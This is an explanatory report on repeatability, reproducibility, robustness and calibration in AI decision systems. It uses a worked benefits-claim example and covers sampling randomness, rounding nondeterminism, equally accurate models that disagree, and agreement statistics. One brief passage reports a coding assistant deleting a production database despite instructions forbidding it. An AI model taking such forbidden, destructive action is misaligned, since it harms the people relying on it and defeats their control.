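# Consistency, Repeatability and Robustness in AI Decision Systems, and the Case for Human Interpretation

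## What an AI decision system produces

An AI decision system is a computer model together with the rule and the people that turn the model's output into an action. Public agencies, hospitals, insurers and banks use such systems to help choose whom to investigate, treat, insure or pay. The model's output is usually a label, a number, a paragraph of text or a proposed next step. How steady the output is and whether it is right are separate questions, and people who test these systems distinguish them using the terms repeatability, reproducibility, robustness, validity and calibration. Some of these terms sound alike, and some fields define them in opposite ways, so it helps to illustrate them with one example.

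### One claim, from form to letter

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims in a month. Of these, 20 are wrong, meaning that the claimant would get money the rules do not allow, but nobody at the agency knows which 20. A model gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100. The agency investigates every claim that scores above 80, which is 50 claims this month.

One of the 50 is a woman who works part time. She files a form with her hours, her rent and the people who live with her. The agency's software joins the form to her earlier claims and the earnings her employer reported, and this joined record is the input. The model's output is a score of 83. The system flags any case that scores above the threshold of 80, so it flags her claim. She receives a letter, and under the agency's procedure the flag sends her file to an investigator and holds up her payment until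 somebody closes the file.

The model produced only the score of 83. Somebody at the agency set the threshold at 80, perhaps because the investigators can handle only 50 files a month. With a threshold of 85, her claim would have gone through. Somebody also decided that a flag stops the payment instead of prompting a phone call. The agency could have a caseworker consider the flag before the letter goes out. Working out what an 83 means for this decision, and whether to act on it, is interpretation. If the caseworker can also change the result before it takes effect, the agency has human review.

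*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly counts data, software, tools and human oversight as parts of a deployed system, along with the model. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, even though no component appears to have failed on its own.

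### Training, testing and chance

Before the model scored anyone, the agency had to train it on many past cases with known answers, here old claims that investigators had already checked. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Developers hold back some of the old cases, called the test set, to measure how the model does on claims outside its training data. Accuracy is the share of test cases with a correct output, so 930 right out of 1,000 is 93%. This figure counts a missed wrong claim and a needless flag as equal mistakes, which matters a good deal when so few claims are wrong.

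Training software commonly starts with random internal numbers and shuffles the past cases. It gets this randomness from a random-number generator, a procedure that produces a long sequence of numbers from one starting number, called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, but changing the seed can produce a slightly different model from the same past cases. The seed also matters after training, in any system that draws random numbers during a run (one execution of the system on one input).

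### Four kinds of model

The model in the example is a trained classifier that produces a risk score. Pan and colleagues call this family predictive models, which map inputs to labels, scores or forecasts. The label is often just the score with a threshold applied, so a score of 83 against a threshold of 80 becomes "flag". The label doesn't show how far the score is above the threshold, so claims scoring 81 and 99 get the same flag.

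A simulation uses written rules for how a process unfolds, including its chance events, to run that process many times on a computer. The agency might simulate a year of claims, staff absences and appeals 500 times, each with a different random seed, to see how the queue would grow if the threshold dropped to 75. The output is a range of possible backlogs, not a decision about any claimant. It can still affect who gets a letter, because the agency may change the threshold based on the results.

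Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model must answer "investigate" or "pay" about a claim and assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature 1, about 60 runs in 100 produce "investigate". The share rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, the model produces "investigate" almost every time.

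Developers can also let a language model call tools, such as a database query or a payment system, and feed the results back to it for the next step. Such a system is an agent, and its output includes actions. In the benefits office, an agent could look up the earnings, write the letter and stop the payment, all before any caseworker saw the flag. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The researchers evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

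Decision models, the newest kind, answer fixed-choice questions about a text with probabilities and write no text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the company TypeSafe released a commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026 and presented it as a new class of model. A request contains the text to be judged, called the "state" (*JEV versus LLMs*, 2026), and one or more questions with their answer options. For the part-time worker, the agency could submit her file, ask whether her declared earnings agree with her employer's report, and offer the options "agree", "disagree" and "cannot tell". The model might return probabilities of 0.22, 0.71 and 0.07.

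In the notation of *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a decision model takes a state s, a question q and a set of options O, and returns a probability distribution p(· | s, q, O) in a single pass. The answer is the option with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. For example, if "disagree" has the highest probability, at 0.71, the answer is "disagree" with a confidence of 0.71. The distribution covers only the options that the caller supplied. If an agency leaves "cannot tell" out of a set of three options, the probabilities of the other two will therefore add up to 100%, even when the file contains little evidence. The answer can be a choice among named options, a yes or no, or a rating on an ordered scale.

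The attraction is mostly price and speed. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted within nine days of the launch and found accuracy gaps on harder tasks. They found no sign that the new interface adds accuracy over reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. They call their review an early map, and newer results are somewhat more favorable to decision models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 of these models as judges of AI-written answers. Five were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks that required picking the best of two or four answers.

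### Five questions about one flag

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails at random at the same rate. This difference matters to the agency in practice. If the errors always fall on self-employed claimants, staff can learn to check those files by hand, but random errors give them no way to know which files to check. Each of the main concepts corresponds to a different question about the system, and answering each question requires a different comparison.

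| Concept | Question about the benefits system | What the agency compares |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Does the same claim get the same answer again? | Repeated runs of one system on one claim |
| Reproducibility | Does it get the same answer after retraining? | The old model's output and the retrained model's |
| Robustness | Does the answer hold when the form is worded differently? | Performance on original and on altered forms |
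| Validity | Does a flag mean that the claim is wrong? | Flags and the findings of a full check |
| Calibration | Is a stated 90% right nine times in ten? | Stated probabilities and observed frequencies |

Repeatability is agreement between runs when everything else stays the same. A decision model samples no text, but its answers can still change between identical runs. Tang and Zheng cite a study of contracts in which 4 of 510 Jev labels changed on an identical repeat. At that rate, the answers for about 8 of the agency's 1,000 claims would change between two runs, though the rate for contracts may not apply to benefit forms. Subramanian repeated 50 requests to five hosted decision models and got the same verdict for 96 to 100% of them.

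Reproducibility means that the same claim gets the same result after the system changes. If the agency retrains the system with a new seed and the woman's score drops from 83 to 78, she gets her money on time, though nothing about her has changed. Consistency covers both repeatability and reproducibility. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for repeated runs under identical conditions, but for agents they also compare the steps taken to reach the result. An agent might flag a claim in two runs but check the earnings record in only one, and an auditor would want to know which.

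Robustness concerns how well a system performs when its input or working conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues test it with rewordings ("cancel my subscription" against "end my plan"), reordered data fields, altered date formats and tools that fail. For example, one claimant may write "my son lives with me" and another "I share the flat with my son". Both describe the same household, so a robust system should do about equally well on both forms.

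Assessing validity requires facts from outside the system. Only 20 claims are wrong, so at least 30 of the 50 flags must be on claims with nothing wrong, and no number of repeat runs would reveal this. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the general point that rerunning code with an undetected error may give the same wrong result.

According to *JEV versus LLMs*, when a calibrated model gives many answers with probability 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. A model calibrated on one set of texts may not be calibrated on another. A score is different from a probability, as the agency's risk scores show. If a score of 83 meant an 83% chance that a claim was wrong, we would expect more than 40 of the 50 claims scoring above 80 to be wrong, but only 20 of the month's claims are wrong.

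### Conflicting definitions

Published definitions of repeatability and reproducibility contradict each other. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range" of related terms, often with conflicting meanings. The strictest definitions come from metrology, the science of measurement, in the international vocabulary produced by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). There, both words refer to precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. For reproducibility, JCGM lists different locations, operators and measuring systems, and adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as practical.

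The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability to mean that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the original authors' code and data, while replicability means that it can do so using materials it developed itself. Version 1.0 badges use these last two terms the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that version 1.1 would swap them to match usage in the wider scientific community, so readers have to check which version a badge uses.

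The National Academies define reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. These definitions are close to ACM's current usage but differ from those in metrology. Suppose a contractor writes new code, gathers new claims and builds a second benefits model whose flags agree with the first model's. ACM would call that replicability, as would the Academies, roughly, but a metrologist would call it reproducibility. If the agency's own staff retrain the model with a new seed, ACM's nearest term is repeatability, though a metrologist could fairly object that a retrained model is a different measuring system.

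Metrology's pair of terms fits a deployed decision system best, because the agency wants to know what happens to an answer when particular conditions change, regardless of who changes them. The fit is imperfect because the vocabulary deals mainly with measured quantities, and a flag is a class. The draft of the next edition (JCGM, 2023) has a separate chapter on such classifying properties, but ISO/IEC still list that edition as unpublished.

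This report adopts metrology's usage and extends it to labels, texts and actions. Repeatability is agreement between outputs when the same system gets the same input again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement between outputs when somebody retrains the system, rebuilds it or runs it elsewhere. The report reserves replicability for scientific findings. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) stresses that neither of the first two terms means much unless the conditions are stated. For example, nobody could check the statement "the flags are 97% reproducible" without details such as "97% of claims kept their flag or non-flag after retraining on the same old claims with a new seed."

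## Why the same case can get different answers

A claimant who files the same form twice can get two different answers for several unrelated reasons. The software may choose its answer partly at random. Rounding errors inside the model may differ when the server is busy. The provider may have changed the model, or the agency may have retrained it. An agency can usually turn off the random choice with one setting, but the other causes are harder to control, and some can't be detected from the output.

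### Random draws

The probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token come from raw scores, or logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, go through the calculation. With only two options it comes down to one formula:

p("investigate") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here e is about 2.718, T is the temperature, and d is the score of "investigate" minus the score of "pay". With scores of 2.0 and 1.6, d is 0.4, which gives the same probabilities as the agency's earlier example.

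To pick an answer, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number below 0.60 produces "investigate" and anything else produces "pay". If the draw is 0.63, the part-time worker is paid. At temperature 0.5, the dividing line moves to 0.69, so the same draw sends her to an investigator. The seed, which has nothing to do with her claim, determines the draw and therefore the outcome at a given temperature.

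The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, because it would divide by zero. Software that accepts this setting usually takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, every run then produces "investigate".

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent choosing its next action in a refund dispute. The raw scores stay the same and only the temperature changes.

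| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent does something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs. At temperature 2, it denies the request about once in 13 runs, compared with roughly once in 1,000 at temperature 0.5. Developers can rule out such unlikely choices with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable options needed to reach a chosen combined probability. With that set to 80% and a temperature of 1, the agent could only look up the order (76% after rescaling) or escalate the case (24%).

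Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each action changes the input to the next step. If an agent takes five steps and the most likely action has a 90% probability at each, only 59% of runs will take the most likely action every time. Runs also vary for reasons outside the model. An employer may correct an earnings record between two runs, or a database query may time out during one of them. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a random seed doesn't control these events, so replaying a run requires saving what the agent's tools returned as well as its random draws.

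### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding ought to give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round. They usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and this makes the order of additions matter. With 1e20 standing for 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

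In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small relative to 1e20. In the second, the two large numbers cancel out first, so 0.1 remains. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab uses this example in its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, along with a less extreme one. Eight numbers whose true sum is zero were added up 10,000 times, each time in a new random order, and produced 102 different totals.

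This shows that order matters, but not why the order would change between two runs. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change to the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. It disputes the common explanation that the order changes because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that match to the last bit, and the operations that produce a language model's next token rarely depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

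A computer that keeps only three significant digits could get either 1,000 or 1,010 for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on how busy the server is. On a busy server, one core (a processing unit on the chip) would handle the whole request, adding from left to right. It would round 1,004 to 1,000 after adding the first 4, and do the same after the second. A quiet server has spare cores, so the software would give the 1,000 to one core and the two 4s to another. The second core would get 8, and the combined 1,008 would round to 1,010.

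Software is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Standard software for language models isn't batch-invariant, because a fixed order would leave processor cores idle. The part-time worker's claim could therefore get one answer on Monday morning and another on Sunday night because a different number of people were using the server. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this effect of server load is the main reason nearly all hosted language models give varying answers at temperature zero, and switching from GPUs to other processors doesn't avoid it.

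To measure the effect, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This first difference was harmless because both are true. A one-word answer would have had far fewer places to diverge. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 responses were identical.

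Hardware and batch size can also change whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small language models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. In FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much less, the deviation was zero. Nine points on AIME'24 is fewer than three problems, and on a set of 500 problems the same model's deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. An agency that tests a system on 30 files could therefore mistake the effect of a hardware change for an improvement in the model.

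Yuan and colleagues also looked at where two texts diverged. In one run, the most likely next word was "know" at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely than "know", at 46.65% to 46.64%. Reasoning models often have near-ties like this, and they write long texts in which changing an early word can lead to different reasoning steps.

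In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts. They ran four open models 50 times per setting on four kinds of processor. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, largest for those between about 0.2 and 0.8, and similar across models and processors. Larger batches increased it.

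The two-option formula explains the pattern. Rounding changes the raw scores by similar amounts at every probability, but the same change in score moves the probability more in the middle of the scale. If the score difference d rises by 0.1, a probability of 60% becomes 62%, whereas 99% becomes 99.1%. With greedy decoding, rounding can change the answer only when the top options are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may therefore be enough to estimate how easily rounding could change an answer, since the near-ties are already visible in its probabilities. Rounding might also explain why 4 in 510 labels from the decision model Jev changed on an identical repeat, because such a model doesn't sample at random, but the providers of hosted models seldom reveal enough for outsiders to check.

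### Hosted models over time

An agency that rents a language model has less control than one that runs its own. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers may change the version of a model without changing its name or telling customers. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. It offers customers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when the underlying system has changed. Even so, it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

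Asking for a dated version of a model removes the most obvious cause of change. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications for Research* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tested whether such a version performs consistently over time. From August to October 2025, one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours, at temperature 1. The 6,930 answers scored 0.63 out of 1 on average, with no upward or downward trend over the three months. However, scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and produced a difference of 0.14 between their highest and lowest points.

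They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. They have not shown that this happens. The obvious next test would be to compare the hosted model with one on a private server.

The rhythms may be weaker than they look. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 even if the time of day made no difference. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of the actual averages was about 0.083. The test for rhythms also checked more than 80 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so it would produce about four false alarms by chance, and Tschisgale and Wulff found six peaks. A single physics problem is also weak evidence that answers depend on the hour. Hosted models may still vary over time, though,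 and the researchers' advice to spread measurements over a full week takes little effort to follow.

### Retraining and equally accurate models

The effects described so far occur while a single model is running. Retraining produces a new model, which may give particular people different results from the old one even if both are equally accurate.

Suppose the agency trains two models on the same old claims with different seeds. Each gets 930 of 1,000 test claims right and 70 wrong, but only 35 of the mistakes are shared. Each model then makes 35 mistakes that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 70 claims. The models are equally accurate, so the agency can't use accuracy to choose between them, and the choice of seed decides which of these 70 claimants get a letter.

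Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for a related problem in training, where the data and training goal do not determine a single model, and models that score equally well on the test set can behave differently under new conditions. The same year, Marx and colleagues used the term predictive multiplicity for cases where nearly equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person, and proposed ways to count the people affected. Cooper and colleagues later measured how often models trained on different resamples of the same data agree about one person.

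*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who found that predictions vary most near the line between the two outcomes and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. In the benefits example, a claim that scores 83 against a threshold of 80 is much more likely to get different answers than one that scores 20.

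Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment in this area for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), training 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays, breast ultrasounds and pictures of blood cells. For each combination of dataset and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting numbers of the last layer. In its main part, which covered 1,000 of the models, statistical tests could distinguish only two from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.

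An image counts as affected if even one of the 50 models disagrees, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of the diagnoses were random. Whether models are "statistically indistinguishable" also depends partly on the number of test images. In one ultrasound group, accuracy differed by up to 16% between statistically indistinguishable models. Some of those models may really have been worse, but the hospital would have no reliable way to tell which. Picking the model with the best score on held-out validation images didn't help much, because that score was a poor predictor of performance on the test images.

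More accurate models disagree less because they make fewer mistakes that could fall on different cases. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, under certain conditions, including good calibration, two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. The agency's two models fit this pattern, with 70 mistakes each and 70 disagreements. In the experiment, a larger design raised average accuracy on ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger design was no more accurate and the overall amount of disagreement barely changed, but about 5% of the images moved into or out of the unanimous group. An upgrade can therefore change which patients' predictions depend on the seed, even if average accuracy and overall disagreement stay the same.

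The seed is only one of many choices. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose which data to use, how to clean them, what type of model to train and what to optimize. A different reasonable choice at any of these steps could have produced a different, equally accurate model. The researchers do not treat this as a failure by the developer. As long as a model makes mistakes, another model could make them about other people.

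### What fixing the seed achieves

With a fixed seed, an auditor can reproduce an answer, provided that the model, input, settings and arithmetic are the same and the software uses its random numbers in the same order. If one seed is used for a month of claims and somebody adds a claim at the top of the list, every later claim gets a different draw. Recording a separate seed for each claim avoids this.

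Batch-invariant software addresses the arithmetic problem but runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests to a small model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds, or about 60% longer, with an improved version. The company had not tried hard to speed up this demonstration, and Joshi and colleagues report that later systems have reduced the slowdown without removing it. Calculating in 32 bits is an alternative, though storing the model that way doubles the memory it needs. Yuan and colleagues developed a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. All of these measures require control of the server, so customers of a hosted service have to rely on the provider to apply them.

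None of them makes the case itself any clearer. If the model gives "investigate" a 60% probability and "pay" 40%, a fixed seed with a draw of 0.63 produces "pay" every time. A repeatability test would then show perfect agreement, although a different seed might have produced "investigate" every time. Similarly, with a fixed training seed the agency can rebuild its model exactly, and the part-time worker will score 83 again. She would still have scored 78 under another seed, but the agency won't know that unless someone trains the second model.

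Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that identical outputs are the wrong goal for language models. In their view, a language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides that range. They worry most about safety tests. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of sampled runs, a test with greedy decoding will probably miss it, while 100 sampled runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once. They also point to methods that sample several chains of reasoning and take the majority answer, which can be more accurate than a single greedy run. They would rather see stable probabilities and meaning than identical text.

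This is a good argument against testing a system with only one run, but a weaker one against making runs reproducible, which Joshi and colleagues themselves call extremely valuable for debugging and some audits. A team can do both. It can run a claim with 100 different seeds, look at the spread of answers, and still replay any run exactly if it recorded the seeds and used batch-invariant software. Identical answers mislead mainly when people take them as evidence that the model's answer involved no uncertainty.

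### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person

If another seed would have spared the part-time worker, she may have a complaint against the agency. Her flag is arbitrary in the sense that an equally accurate model, which the agency had no reason to reject, would have let her claim through. Lockfisch and colleagues describe the same worry about a patient whose treatment may depend on which model the hospital happened to choose rather than on the patient's own data. Black and colleagues (2022) describe a "crisis of justifiability". A lender normally defends a rejection by saying that its model is accurate, but this defense fails if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

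Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that arbitrariness alone is usually not a moral wrong. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant had no right to that particular job and can apply elsewhere. They worry about arbitrariness on a large scale. When many organizations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, they may all arbitrarily reject the same person.

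Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in ten. On this view, disagreement between models can protect people, and an industry that settled on one model with one fixed seed would be less fair, even though its decisions would be more consistent.

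The argument is weaker when a person has nowhere else to apply. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that conflicting models may do little harm when the stakes are low, and may even prevent systematic exclusion, but consider such models a serious risk in medicine, where a patient may act on a single diagnosis. Frohnapfel and colleagues also object to arbitrariness in any single decision with substantial consequences for a person. A benefits agency, for example, is the only body that can pay a claim, so one arbitrary flag shuts the claimant out as completely as ten employers using the same model would shut out a job applicant. Creel and Hellman allow for special circumstances, and a state monopoly over someone's income is plausibly one.

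Caseworkers are inconsistent too, as the agency might argue, and Tschisgale and Wulff cite evidence that human judgment varies with fatigue and the time of day. But a claimant can ask a caseworker for reasons and argue with them, which isn't possible when the answer depends on a random seed. Choosing a model at random for each claim would not help much, because two people with identical files could get different answers on the same day. One fixed model would treat them alike, but someone just above the threshold could lose out month after month because of a single choice made during training.

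As a more practical remedy, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that developers deliberately train several equally accurate models, record the cases on which the models disagree, and give this information to the organizations that use the system. They argue that the EU's AI Act already supports this approach, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. No court has tested this reading, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. But the ethical case doesn't depend on the law. Retraining a small risk model a few dozen times is a small burden compared with the harm of wrongly stopping someone's income, and an agency that never tries it cannot tell the part-time worker whether she was flagged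 because of her file or because of the random seed.

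## Measuring whether an answer is stable or random

To find out whether an answer is stable, an agency has to run the same claims through its system more than once and compare the outputs. The runs are usually cheap, but the results are easy to misread. A system that flags 5% of claims at random gives the same result in two runs for about 90% of them. Another system may have nearly the same accuracy in every run and still give different answers on most individual cases.

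### Running the test

The agency should first fix every setting it controls, including the model version, prompt, temperature and threshold, at the values it uses for real claims. The exception is any seed, which should change from run to run. A trained classifier like the one behind the agency's risk scores will usually return the same score every time for the same claim, so comparing the current model with retrained copies is more useful. The same statistics work for repeated runs and retrained copies.

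The test needs two sets of claims. A random sample from an ordinary month shows how often answers change overall, and a set of borderline claims, such as those scoring between 75 and 85, shows how often answers change where small differences matter. The agency should report the two rates separately, because extra borderline claims would inflate the overall rate. Sometimes the repeated answers already exist. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) compared two classifications of each of about 15,000 child-welfare records that happened to appear in two separate data extracts.

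Each run has to start in a fresh session so that the model doesn't see its earlier answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested 26 models on decision scenarios in Korean and found that models can reverse a decision when their previous answer is included in the input. The reversal rate ranged from 1% to 85% across models. Hosted services can cause the opposite problem if they store an answer and return it when the same request arrives again. The outputs are then identical because the model ran only once. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) avoided commercial services partly for this reason.

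The agency should also spread the runs over at least a week, as Tschisgale and Wulff advise, since server load or an unannounced update may affect the answers. It should record every output, error and missing answer with its date and time. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) planned 627 runs but got only 557 outputs. A model that failed on a prompt once was more likely to fail on it again, so the remaining outputs overrepresented models that finish their tasks. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, recommend reporting the model version, the prompt version, the sampling settings and the number of runs along with the results.

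### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of claims that get the same answer in two runs. Suppose a broken system ignores the forms and flags each claim with a probability of 5%. The chance that it flags a given claim in both runs is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance that it flags the claim in neither is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The two runs therefore agree on 90.5% of claims, almost entirely because neither flags most of them. Of 50 claims flagged in the first run, the system would flag only two or three again in the second.

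Now suppose the agency tests its real system on 1,000 claims and finds 97% agreement, with 50 flags in each run:

| | Flag in second run | No flag in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Flag in first run | 35 | 15 |
| No flag in first run | 15 | 935 |

Only 3% of the claims got a different result on the second run, but 15 of the 50 flags disappeared and 15 other claimants were flagged instead. A manager who looks only at the monthly total would see 50 flags both times and miss the change.

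Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Under a convention that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. An agency that stops payments shouldn't find that label reassuring, since 30% of its flags disappeared on the second run.

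Raw agreement and kappa can rank results in opposite orders. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for several facts about research papers, using Fleiss's kappa, which can handle more than two raters. Raters agreed 91.6% of the time on whether a data repository was available, with a kappa of 0.36. They agreed only 68.7% of the time on whether a paper cited its data, but kappa was higher, at 0.49. These figures compare raters rather than repeated runs, but the same thing happens with runs when one answer is rare.

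Kappa can be low for a rare answer even when few cases change. Some researchers therefore add a prevalence-adjusted version, as the child-welfare study did in its comparison with human experts. With two possible answers, this version is twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.94 for the agency. It again hides the lost flags, because it treats chance agreement as 50%. The agency would do better to publish the four counts in the table and the share of first-run flags that recurred, which is 70% here.

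### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Accuracy can stay almost constant from run to run even when many answers change, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that total accuracy for the same model and prompt varied by at most 1.6 percentage points across five runs of a full set of questions. The ranking of the models also stayed the same, so the runs are good evidence about the ranking but weak evidence about any one answer.

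Pinhanez and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. At temperature 1, the small open model Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 42.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just 11% of the questions. A version trained to follow instructions lost about 3 points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, while its share of consistently answered questions fell from 79% to 50%. Three larger models answered between 87% and 99% of questions consistently. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but in any model, changes in individual answers can cancel out and leave average accuracy stable.

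### Outcome consistency and repeated success

Rabanser and colleagues define a measure that separates steady failures from random ones. They run each task several times and calculate its success rate p, which is 0.8 if four runs in five succeed. Then:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two systems are both 80% accurate. System A always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, so every task scores 1, as does the system overall. System B fails one run in five on every task, so every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

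Two related measures describe what happens over k runs of a task. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them succeed, or p^k. Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. The results for eight runs are very different for the two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
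| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@8 | 80% | more than 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

A programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works would prefer System B. An agency that acts on every output should pay more attention to pass^k. If an agent handles a type of claim correctly 90% of the time, the chance that eight claimants in the same position all get the right result is 0.9^8, or 43%. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

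Pass^8 has to be calculated from each task's own success rate. Raising System A's overall accuracy of 80% to the eighth power gives 17%, but its real pass^8 is 80%.

For tasks with two outcomes, outcome consistency equals twice the chance that two runs agree, minus one, so it has the same problem with rare outcomes as raw agreement. A system that fails at random in 5% of runs on every task scores 0.81, and no system with an average accuracy of 95% can score lower. Outcome consistency is therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Comparisons are fairest between systems of similar accuracy.

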